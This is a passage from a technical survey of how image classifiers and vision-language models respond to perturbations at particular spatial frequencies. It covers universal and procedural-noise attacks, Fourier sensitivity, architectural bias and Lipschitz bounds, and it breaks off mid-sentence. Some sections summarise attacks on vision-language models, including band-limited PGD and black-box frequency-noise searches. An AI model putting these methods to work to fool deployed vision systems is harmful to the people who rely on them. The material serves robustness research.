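The hard-edged wave keeps only the sign of the smooth wave at each pixel, so every pixel value changes by the full 10/255. This makes its L2 norm about 40 per cent larger than the smooth wave's, which may account for some of its advantage. At 20/255, the smooth wave changed 62.3 to 76.3 per cent of predictions, and random noise changed 14.9 to 19.7 per cent.

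The last column shows the results of a transferred attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbations on their own trained networks, and Tsuzuku and Sato applied them to networks they had trained themselves, two of which had extra batch normalisation. For each network, though, the table gives the most successful of the available perturbations. A universal perturbation computed on the target itself is much more effective, as with the 85 per cent on CaffeNet. A single wave therefore comes fairly close to a transferred universal perturbation but falls well short of one computed on the target.

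Tsuzuku and Sato also plotted the Fourier spectra of the older perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed for six networks. Compared with random noise and ordinary photographs, these perturbations were stronger at the low and middle frequencies to which the ImageNet networks were most sensitive. On the smaller datasets, perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which differ from image to image, were also concentrated at the sensitive frequencies. Neither method explicitly selects frequencies, so this supports the idea that ordinary attacks exploit the same weakness. However, the comparison was by eye and does not measure how much of an attack's success comes from those frequencies.

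### Is convolution the cause?

Tsuzuku and Sato tested whether sensitivity to stripes could come simply from the training images. They trained a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer has its own weight for every input, on the same small datasets. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, and in most cases it lacked the sensitive frequencies that the convolutional networks had.

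This result rules out the explanation that waves of these frequencies would disrupt any classifier trained on these images. It does not show that convolution causes the difference, because the fully connected network was also much shallower than most of the convolutional ones and had no pooling. Fully connected networks also generally classify CIFAR-10 much less accurately, and a network that extracts less detail from photographs may be less sensitive to waves as well.

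A small experiment by Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, suggests how convolution could produce the effect. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network of about equal size to distinguish just two images, a grey square with a vertical black stripe down the middle and one with a horizontal stripe. They then searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each network's answer. The perturbation for the fully connected network was mainly one false stripe in the centre, while the one for the convolutional network was a set of stripes repeated across the whole image, with half the L2 norm (12.6 against 25.1).

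A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a faint false stripe counts as evidence wherever it appears, and many faint stripes add up. The fully connected network had learned to use only the centre of the image. Benz and colleagues call the link vague, and evidence from two training images can only be suggestive. Stripes also distinguished the two classes in this experiment, whereas they don't distinguish cats from lorries.

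Tsuzuku and Sato proposed that a change of architecture might protect against universal perturbations. Benz and colleagues cast doubt on this in the same paper, where they found that MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with fully connected layers, is extremely vulnerable to such perturbations. But MLP-Mixer still has convolution's main feature, shared weights. It applies the same weights to every patch, which is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. Shared weights could therefore still be part of the cause, and neither comparison separates their effect from that of the networks' other differences.

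### Patterns that are not pure waves

If networks are sensitive to waves because convolution responds strongly to them, patterns that resemble waves should also fool the networks. Gabor noise is a good test of this. A Gabor kernel is a small patch of striped wave that fades towards its edges, and Gabor noise is the sum of many copies at random positions. When all the copies have the same stripe spacing and direction, the noise looks like slightly irregular stripes, and its strength is spread over a narrow range of frequencies.

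Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, drew 1,000 Gabor noise patterns at random and added each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing pixel values by at most 12/256. The median pattern changed 55.5 per cent of predictions for VGG-19, 46.8 per cent for ResNet-50 and 34.9 per cent for Inception v3. The medians for random noise were 21.0, 25.8 and 13.2 per cent. The ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 changed about 70 per cent of its predictions, and on each of the other two networks they changed more predictions than at least three quarters of all the patterns.

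Individual photographs varied widely around the averages. On Inception v3, a quarter of the photographs kept their label under practically every pattern, while another quarter changed label under about two thirds of the patterns or more. A universal perturbation therefore works on a large share of images, but not all of them.

The group had already tried a wider range of patterns in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018). They tested two kinds of procedural noise, which computer graphics artists generate from a short formula: Gabor noise, and Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that they passed through a sine function to produce winding bands. They limited the noise to 16/255 and counted every wrong label, including errors that the network already made on clean images, so their figures are error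 rates, not fool ratios.

Inception v3 misclassified 22.3 per cent of the clean images. The median error rate was 27.0 per cent with random noise, 49.1 per cent with Gabor noise and 57.7 per cent with Perlin noise. The most effective Perlin pattern gave error rates of 73.2 per cent on Inception v3, 86.7 per cent on VGG-19 and 77.4 per cent on ResNet-50.

The Perlin result fits the simple theory less well, because winding bands contain waves in many directions yet changed more labels than the straighter Gabor stripes. But the linear argument predicts only the size of a layer's response, which need not determine how many labels change. Co and colleagues propose more broadly that networks are sensitive to combinations of the simple features their early layers detect, such as edges and stripes. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense (2021)* later reported procedural patterns that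 worked even better than Perlin noise.

Most Gabor patterns spread the predictions over many classes. For about nine in ten patterns, no single label accounted for more than 9 per cent of the images. Sometimes, though, the network mistakes the pattern for an object with a similar texture. With the strongest Gabor pattern, Inception v3 labelled 37.8 per cent of the misclassified images "window screen".

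Procedural noise has few parameters, so an attacker can search them quickly, but this also limits how often the attack can succeed. Perlin noise has four, which Co and colleagues chose separately for each photograph using Bayesian optimisation, this time with access to the network's class probabilities. With at most 100 queries per image, they succeeded on 91.6 per cent of images, after an average of seven queries. An attack that searched over all pixel values succeeded on 36.7 per cent under the same limit, but with up to 10,000 queries it reached 96.9 per cent and overtook the Perlin attack.

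The weakness extends beyond classifiers to YOLO v3, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns cut its standard accuracy score by at least half.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Since these experiments, vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many systems. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to let each patch draw information from all the others. Vision-language models usually pass the image through a vision transformer before a language model answers questions about it. Recent studies have tested both kinds of model with frequency-based perturbations, but many of these perturbations are optimised, so their success provides little evidence of how a model would respond to a fixed wave.

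Evidence from unoptimised perturbations is limited. *FastDINOv2 (2025)* applied the one-wave-at-a-time test to DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, and to a version trained on a different schedule. The new schedule lowered the error rate at most frequencies, especially low to middle ones, but raised it between the middle and high frequencies. Sensitivity therefore depends on frequency in vision transformers too, and training can shift it between frequencies.

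In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, low-frequency and high-frequency noise each changed about half of the answers from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. Rotating the picture changed 12 per cent of answers in the study's main test. The model is clearly sensitive to noise, but the study did not test single waves.

Optimised attacks are far more successful. In the same study, PGD succeeded on 81 per cent of the samples when it could use all frequencies, and on about as many when it could use only low or only high ones. Success within a band is therefore poor evidence that the model is especially weak there.

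In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) returned to Gabor patterns but optimised them. Their attack describes a perturbation by its match with a large, overlapping set of Gabor patterns at different positions and frequencies. It then runs a form of PGD that limits a weighted total of those matches. They report that it beats earlier pixel-based and frequency-based attacks, including when they transfer the perturbations to other architectures. Because the attack limits the weighted total rather than the largest pixel change, the size of its advantage depends on how one equates the two limits.

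Two other papers also aim at transfer. *TESSER (2025)* optimises perturbations on a vision transformer, with a frequency-based penalty so that they also work on convolutional networks. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models (2026)* learns universal perturbations for images and text on a substitute model. The image perturbation is a fixed pattern when used, but unlike a wave, the attacker has to optimise it first.

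An attacker without gradients can still optimise by trial and error. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) added random noise in a chosen frequency band, kept the version that moved the model's answer furthest, and repeated this up to five times. They asked Qwen2-VL-7B to rate from 0 to 10 how real an image looked, and tried 20 versions of high-frequency noise per step. Across ten datasets, the average rating moved by 0.09 to 0.72 points in the intended direction. The share of genuine CIFAR-10 photographs that the model judged real fell from 89 to 72 per cent, but on the four other sets of real photographs it fell by less than two percentage points.

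Vice and colleagues also used middle-frequency noise to change the model's captions. They aimed for a difference of 0.5 between the old and new captions, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning, but the average differences ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. They describe the vulnerability as critical, though most of these shifts are modest. The main comparisons are with clean images, and without results for unselected noise, it is hard to know how much the search contributed.

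## Which frequencies matter most, and is the cause the architecture or the data?

The Single Fourier Attack finds the one frequency that changes the most labels. Explaining why that frequency works requires measuring a network's response across the whole spectrum. Researchers have measured this by adding waves to images, removing frequencies from them, and computing how steeply the loss changes with each frequency.

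### Adding one wave at a time

In 2019, Yin and colleagues tested each network with one wave at a time and plotted the error rates as a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. For CIFAR-10, they fixed the L2 norm of each wave at 4.

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, standard networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The waves used on CIFAR-10 were too strong for its map to give a fine ranking of the remaining frequencies. A norm of 4, spread over the 32 × 32 pixels of one colour channel, gives a typical change of 32/255 per pixel, more than four times as much as in Tsuzuku and Sato's test.

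The maps depended heavily on how the network was trained. Yin and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on images with random noise added and another with adversarial training. Both were far more robust than a standard network to high-frequency waves, but slightly less robust to the lowest frequencies. When the researchers added noise only in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

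The same pattern appears with more ordinary image damage, as in CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage to the CIFAR-10 test images. Random noise has far more high-frequency content than photographs, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity. AutoAugment trains the network on a varied mixture of image transformations.

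| Test images | Standard | Trained with noise | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Training with noise raised accuracy on impulse noise by 29 percentage points and lowered it on fog by 18. AutoAugment mostly avoided this trade-off, so improving robustness to high-frequency corruptions does not have to reduce robustness to low-frequency ones.

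However, the frequency content of image damage does not by itself predict how well a network will handle it. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. They suggest that low frequencies are harder for a network to ignore than high ones because most of the content of photographs is at low frequencies.

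### Removing frequencies

A network may be sensitive to a frequency that its accuracy barely depends on. To test dependence more directly, one can filter some frequencies out of the test images and measure how far accuracy falls.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, deleted all frequencies above a cut-off. This leaves most of a photograph intact, because the power of its waves falls roughly with the square of their frequency, and people could still easily recognise the objects. But the error rate of a 200-layer network trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 5.2 to 23.4 per cent at a cut-off of 11 cycles per image. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the error rate rose from 1.9 to 8.3 per cent at a cut-off of only 4.25 cycles, so that network depended much less on fine detail. Depth made little difference, since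 a 92-layer network lost only about two percentage points more than the 200-layer one on CIFAR-10.

The standard network had come to rely on the frequencies that filtering removed, although it could almost have done without them. When Jo and Bengio trained the 200-layer network on filtered CIFAR-10 images, its error rate was 7.1 per cent on filtered test images and 6.4 per cent on ordinary ones. They took this as evidence that networks learn surface statistics and not concepts. A simpler explanation is that networks do badly on any type of image missing from their training data. Training on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered images reduced the gap between the best and worst test sets from 18 points to 2, though Jo and Bengio doubted that this had taught the network any concepts.

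*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) repeated the CIFAR-10 test at several cut-offs with a smaller network. Accuracy fell from 94.9 per cent on ordinary images to 78.1 per cent with a cut-off of 11 cycles, close to Jo and Bengio's figure, and to 24.9 per cent with a cut-off of 7 cycles.

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adding noise at particular frequencies disrupted the models more than filtering those frequencies out. Added noise can give a network false evidence, whereas filtering only removes evidence.

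### Why networks use fine detail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original, and a high-frequency part, which people can barely see. They show eight images that a network classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part, but incorrectly from the low-frequency part. These examples were selected, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

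Training rewards a network for predicting labels, whether or not people can see the patterns it uses. High frequencies carry edges and fine texture, which can help distinguish a cat from a lorry. Wang and colleagues propose that a network learns low frequencies first, because they predict the label best, and then adds high frequencies to improve accuracy. In their experiment, a network trained on correct labels could classify about 40 per cent of heavily blurred training images after one pass through the data. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels learned almost nothing from the blurred images. It had to memorise each picture and showed no preference for low frequencies.

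How much accuracy the fine detail adds depends on the rest of the training. On ordinary test images, Wang and colleagues' network scored 85.6 per cent after ordinary training and 75.2 per cent after training on images with frequencies above 12 cycles removed. In Jo and Bengio's more accurate networks, training on filtered images lowered accuracy by only about one point.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the high-frequency parts of images. These networks scored between 9 and 20 per cent on ordinary images, where guessing gives 10. The test images looked nothing like the training images, so the low scores do not show that fine detail contains little information. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet networks did much better when trained and tested on only high frequencies.

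Reliance on detail that people cannot see limits a network's robustness. Suppose a network classifies a photograph correctly but misclassifies it when someone removes the high frequencies. The removal is a perturbation that leaves the picture looking the same to a person, so the network cannot be robust on that photograph to every perturbation of that size. Wang and colleagues state this formally, but their result applies only if the size limit is large enough to allow the removal, and removing all fine detail may change some pixels by far more than 8/255.

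### The gradient at each frequency

Heat maps need a separate test for every wave, and their results depend on the strength of the waves. Krishnamachari and colleagues instead defined Fourier-sensitivity from the input gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. A Fourier transform of this gradient gives the slope with respect to each wave.

To see why, write an image as a list of pixel values $x$, and let $z=Fx$ be the amount of each wave in it. Here $F$ is the Fourier transform, scaled so that it preserves lengths. Such a transform is called unitary, and its inverse is its conjugate transpose $F^*$, so $x=F^*z$. Let $g$ be the input gradient. A small change $dz$ in the amounts of the waves changes the image by $dx=F^*dz$, and the loss changes by

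$$dL=g^*dx=g^*F^*dz=(Fg)^*dz$$

The gradient with respect to $z$ is $Fg$, the Fourier transform of the ordinary gradient, because the product of $Fg$ with $dz$ gives the change in the loss.

For example, a row of two pixels has a flat part, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and a striped part, $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. Suppose the loss has a slope of 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. Transforming these slopes in the same way gives $(3-1)/\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for the striped part. This matches the true slope, because increasing the striped part by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises the first pixel by $\epsilon/\sqrt2$ and lowers the second by the same amount, so the loss rises by $3\epsilon/\sqrt2-\epsilon/\sqrt2$, or about $1.41\epsilon$. The match depends on this scaling. If we defined the striped part as $x_1-x_2$, the transformed gradient would be 2 but the true slope would be 1.

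Krishnamachari and colleagues then group the waves into bands by spatial frequency. With $G=Fg$, and $r(u,v)$ the distance of frequency $(u,v)$ from zero, rounded to a whole number, the share of band $k$ is

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|G(u,v)|^2}$$

The shares add up to 1. A network's Fourier-sensitivity is the list of these shares averaged over many images, 1,000 in their experiments.

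The measure consists of shares, so it does not reflect the gradient's overall size. Making every slope ten times steeper leaves the shares unchanged, so a fragile network and a robust one can have the same Fourier-sensitivity. Krishnamachari and colleagues also average the gradient over the three colour channels before transforming it, which cancels sensitivity to patterns with opposite signs in different colours.

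The bands also contain different numbers of frequencies. On a 32 × 32 image, band 1 has 8 and band 15 has 84. A network equally sensitive to every frequency would therefore have a share about ten times larger in band 15 than in band 1. A profile that rises with frequency is partly a result of this difference in band size.

### Evidence that the data matter

By this measure, standard CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to high frequencies, SVHN networks to low ones, and ImageNet networks to a wide range with a peak in the middle. Krishnamachari and colleagues used ResNet-50 for all three datasets, so the difference must come from the images and the training settings. With single-wave noise, the CIFAR-10 network likewise made most errors at medium to high frequencies, and the SVHN network at low to medium ones. Waves of norm 4 reduced average accuracy over all frequencies from 94.9 to 31.5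 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.4 to 77.4 per cent on SVHN.

Changing the images within one dataset also changes how sensitive a network is to different frequencies. When Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, blur or JPEG compression, the networks became more sensitive to low frequencies, presumably because the damage had made high frequencies less useful.

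The most direct evidence comes from a 2020 experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. They measured a network's margin at each frequency, which is how far an image must be changed at that frequency before the network labels it differently. A small margin means high sensitivity. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes how the swap takes an image's discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, flips the grid of frequencies vertically and horizontally, and converts the result back into an image. The margins swapped too, which would not have happened if the architecture alone determined which frequencies matter. For any one dataset, the margins followed similar trends across different architectures.

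CIFAR-10 was an exception because its margins were already nearly uniform across the spectrum, leaving little to swap. This result may describe much the same behaviour as Krishnamachari and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to high frequencies, although the two seem to conflict. High-frequency bands contain more waves, so they would have larger shares of the sensitivity even if it were uniform per wave.

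*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) fits this reading. It also finds that CIFAR-10 networks use information from the whole frequency spectrum, while SVHN networks use mainly low frequencies.

### Attacks follow the network's sensitivity

PGD follows the input gradient, so its perturbations should have mostly the same frequencies as the gradient. There is no reason to expect these to be high in general, although many researchers have described adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, and some have built defences on that assumption.

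Krishnamachari and colleagues computed PGD perturbations under an L2 limit and found that their spectra closely resembled each network's Fourier-sensitivity. When they used a regulariser to make a network most sensitive to middle frequencies, the perturbations also moved to middle frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations for a standard CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly over the spectrum, so they are high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies.

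*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset, and differ greatly between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that they also depend on the network. Perturbations for a network that relied more on low frequencies contained more of them than perturbations for a standard network.

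The match is less exact at the level of individual waves. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, compared the spectrum of each network's gradient with that of its perturbations and found rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.50, where 1 would mean the frequencies had the same ranking in both. They suggest that an attack needs only some of the directions a network is sensitive to. An L-infinity limit may also weaken the match, because PGD then keeps only the sign of each slope, which adds frequencies the gradient lacks.

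Attacks can also succeed at frequencies other than the ones they mostly use. Yin and colleagues argued that an attacker who searched at low frequencies would easily find errors there, so defences that remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, should not be expected to stop an optimised attack. The band-limited PGD results in *Same Answer, Different Representations* support this for vision-language models. The evidence for ImageNet classifiers is less clear. Krishnamachari and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker in which low-frequency attacks could not easily fool standard networks, though adversarially trained networks were vulnerable to them in some settings.

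### Why small filters might favour high frequencies

If architectures trained on the same images have different weaknesses, the data can't be the only cause. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that convolution with small filters adds a preference for high frequencies through implicit bias, the tendency of training to settle on one kind of solution when many fit the training data equally well.

The analysis starts from a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) about linear networks. Training a fully connected network tends to find the solution with the smallest weights overall. With convolutional filters as wide as the image, training tends to find solutions that use only a few frequencies. The theorem does not determine whether those frequencies are high or low.

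Real filters are much smaller than the image. Ortega Caro and colleagues invoke the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter that is narrow in space cannot also be narrow in frequency. For a one-dimensional filter with a single weight, exactly half of the squared gain lies in the upper half of the frequency range. The share is at least 18 per cent for two weights and at least 5 per cent for three, whatever the weights' values. A filter as wide as the image can have zero gain in that half.

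The principle is symmetrical, which weakens this argument. The same minimum shares apply to the lower half of the range, so the principle shows that small filters respond to a broad range of frequencies, not that they favour high ones. The extension to several layers is also flawed, because the proof caps a stack's low-frequency share at the product of its layers' shares, and this limit fails for some filters. Averaging three neighbouring pixels puts 92 per cent of the squared gain in the lower half of the range, and averaging twice puts 99 per cent there, which is more than the product of the two shares. The case for a high-frequency preference therefore depends on the experiments.

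The group trained networks with filters from 3 × 3 up to 32 × 32 on greyscale CIFAR-10. Smaller filters led to more high-frequency content in the network's overall weights, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. The journal version of this work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extended the comparison to five datasets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, small filters gave higher-frequency perturbations than full-width filters did.

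To separate the effect of small filters from that of shared weights, they also trained locally connected networks, which use equally small filters but learn separate weights for every position. Their perturbations had less high-frequency content than those of small-filter convolutional networks, especially when the networks were deep. The full effect therefore requires both small filters and shared weights.

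### Hiding the answer in the image

Ortega Caro and colleagues then tested whether different architectures would find the same hidden clue to an image's class. For each CIFAR-10 class, they generated one random pattern within a narrow band of frequencies and added it, too faintly for people to notice, to every training and test image of that class. A network that detected the pattern could predict the label from it alone.

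The networks in this test were linear, so without the pattern they classified only about 40 per cent of images correctly. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, that Caro and colleagues reported for networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | No pattern | Low frequency | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-filter convolution | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.17 | 98.47 |
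| Locally connected | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.36 | 54.73 |
| Full-width convolution | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.80 | 40.97 |

All three networks used the low-frequency pattern. With the high-frequency pattern, small-filter convolution reached 98.47 per cent, the locally connected network reached 54.73 per cent, and full-width convolution stayed at 40.97 per cent, almost the same as without any pattern. Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested a fully connected network, which reached 41.21 per cent.

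The fully connected network failed because training found a different solution from the one small-filter convolution learned, not because it lacked capacity. Stacked linear layers compute a linear function, and a fully connected linear network can represent any linear function, including the one the convolutional network learned. Depth also mattered, since small-filter convolution reached only 53.60 per cent with one hidden layer.

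Networks can be compared within a column of the table but not across columns, because the group made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one. They chose these strengths to balance the pattern against the image's own content in each band and to make the task as hard as possible. The setting is also artificial, because real photographs do not contain perfect high-frequency labels.

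In a related test, they scattered the pattern over randomly chosen frequencies and included ReLU networks. With the pattern at about a tenth of all frequencies, accuracy rose from 56.7 to 97.8 per cent for small-filter convolution, from 52.4 to 87.2 per cent for full-width convolution, and from 48.5 to 54.9 per cent for the fully connected network. The advantage of convolution therefore extends beyond linear networks, although this test did not compare high and low frequencies.

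On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, architecture made no visible difference to the frequencies of the perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. On their account, the data determine which frequencies can help with the task, and the architecture affects which of those the network learns to use. This would explain both why margins follow the data when researchers swap the frequencies and why architectures trained on the same images differ. SVHN fits this account less well, because Ortega Caro and colleagues list it among the datasets with useful high-frequency information, whereas Krishnamachari and colleagues and *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* found that networks trained on it rely mainly on low frequencies.

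### Convolutional networks and transformers

If small shared filters favour high frequencies, vision transformers should favour them less. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a convolutional network whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80 per cent. Perturbations for the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies, and this effect was stronger with larger patches.

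Like MLP-Mixer, a vision transformer still shares weights between patches in its first layer. When the group gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies. Caro and colleagues found a similar ordering among networks already trained on ImageNet. Perturbations had the highest frequencies for purely convolutional networks, intermediate frequencies for hybrids of convolutional networks and transformers, and the lowest for transformers. These networks differ in many other ways, so the patch experiment is better evidence for the role of shared weights.

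Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers on CIFAR-10. They removed all frequencies above a cut-off from the adversarial images, then raised the cut-off step by step.

At a very low cut-off, convolutional networks did equally badly on attacked and clean images because both were too blurred. As the cut-off rose, accuracy on clean images kept rising, but accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40 per cent and then fell to zero, so most of the attack was in the middle and high frequencies. For transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones at the lowest cut-offs, and accuracy on attacked images began to fall at lower frequencies than it did for convolutional networks, so most of the attack was in the low and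 middle frequencies. The pattern held on two other datasets and for four attack methods.

Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the harmful frequencies can make a convolutional network less vulnerable. They computed the perturbations against the unfiltered network, so their test supports this only for attackers who do not know about the filter.

Krishnamachari and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an ImageNet transformer, which was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and Inception v3, a convolutional network that was more sensitive to low ones. They measured shares of the gradient rather than the effects of finished perturbations, and single pretrained networks can differ for many reasons besides architecture. Still, the contrast between transformers and convolutional networks is a tendency with exceptions.

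A shift towards lower frequencies did not make the networks hard to attack. Ortega Caro and colleagues ran PGD with a limit of 8/255 against all their CIFAR-10 networks, including those with full-width filters and the transformers without shared patch weights, and it succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of images for each network.

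## How do norm penalties on filter weights limit the sensitivity?

Instead of changing which frequencies a network is weak at, a regulariser can limit how much each layer amplifies any pattern, whatever its frequency.

### The product bound

A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The smallest such $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant. For a linear layer it equals the spectral norm. For a ReLU it is 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Each layer can multiply a change by at most its own constant, so a plain stack of layers with matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$ satisfies

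$$L\le\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_K\|_2$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such a bound, $L$, into a guarantee. If the highest class score for an image exceeds the second highest by $M$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below $M/(\sqrt2L)$ can change the label, because the gap between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the L2 norm of the change in the score vector. This distance is called the image's certificate.

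The formula also shows that a small constant $L$ does not by itself make a network robust. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both $L$ and the margins by 1,000, so the network gives every input, attacked or not, the same label as before. A norm penalty helps only if it shrinks the margins by a smaller factor than it shrinks $L$.

### Why the bound is loose

The pattern that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most. For the averaging filter followed by the Laplacian, the product bound is 1 × 8 = 8, but the true highest gain of the pair is 4/3, because each filter weakens or erases the pattern that the other amplifies most.

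ReLUs make the product bound looser still. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope stays between 0 and 1. For example, a network that adds ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$) outputs $|x|$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two layers has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, which gives a bound of 2. The network never reaches this bound because only one ReLU is active at a time. If absolute values replaced the ReLUs, the output would be $2|x|$ and the bound would be exact.

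These errors multiply with depth. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the product bound for ResNet-50 on ImageNet exceeded the largest stretch they could find near real training images by about 40 orders of magnitude. The measured figure is probably much closer to the truth. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could sample the whole input area densely, the dense sample gave 144, close to the measured figure of 136 and well below the product bound of 389. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a much smaller gap than the one for ResNet-50, with a bound of 727 and a largest measured value of 19.28.

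Halving one layer's norm halves the bound on the network's sensitivity, but it may barely change how the network responds to real images. Only tests on trained networks can show how much the response changes.

### What weight decay and L1 control

Take a one-channel filter $K$ on an $N\times N$ image with wrap-around padding, and let $A$ be its matrix. The Frobenius norm of $A$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Each weight appears $N^2$ times in the matrix, so

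$$\|A\|_F=N\sqrt{\sum_{p,q}K_{p,q}^2}=\sqrt{\sum_{u,v}g(u,v)^2}$$

Weight decay directly limits a filter's typical gain on random noise, but limits its highest gain only indirectly. Kanai and colleagues use the inequality $\|A\|_2\le\|A\|_F$, which holds because the largest singular value cannot exceed the square root of the sum of the squares of all the singular values.

L1 regularisation limits the induced infinity norm, the most that any output value can change when no input value changes by more than 1. As with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear score, the worst case gives the sum of the absolute weights. This sum bounds every gain, because adding waves with different phases can only cause some of them to cancel:

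$$g(u,v)=\left|\sum_{p,q}K_{p,q}\,e^{2\pi i(up+vq)/N}\right|\le\sum_{p,q}|K_{p,q}|=\|A\|_\infty$$

For the two example filters on a 32 × 32 image, the norms are:

| Filter | Root of summed squared weights | Frobenius norm | Induced infinity norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.33 | 10.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Laplacian | 4.47 | 143 | 8 | 8 |

The induced infinity norm equals the highest gain here, because the averaging filter's weighted terms add in phase on flat grey and the Laplacian's do so on the checkerboard. The norm can be larger than the highest gain for other filters. For example, a row of weights 1, 1 and −1 has a sum of absolute values of 3, but no wave puts all three terms in phase, so the highest gain is only $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24.

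The Frobenius norm of the convolution matrix is a poor bound on the highest gain because it grows with the image while the gain stays the same. For a filter with nine weights, the highest gain is at most the sum of their absolute values, which is at most three times the square root of the sum of their squares. This better bound is 1 for the averaging filter and 13.4 for the Laplacian, whatever the image size.

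The inequality for the induced infinity norm holds only for a single channel. A layer that copies one channel into four has an induced infinity norm of 1 but a spectral norm of 2. The L1 penalty still bounds the spectral norm because it sums the absolute weights across all channels.

Both penalties reduce the highest gain by making the whole filter smaller. Dividing the Laplacian by 8 brings its checkerboard gain down to 1, but it also cuts its gain on stripes that repeat every 8 pixels from 0.59 to 0.07, which didn't need reducing.

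### Clipping the highest gains

The spectral norm constraint sets a limit $c$ and lowers only the singular values above it. The algorithm of Sedghi and colleagues has five steps:

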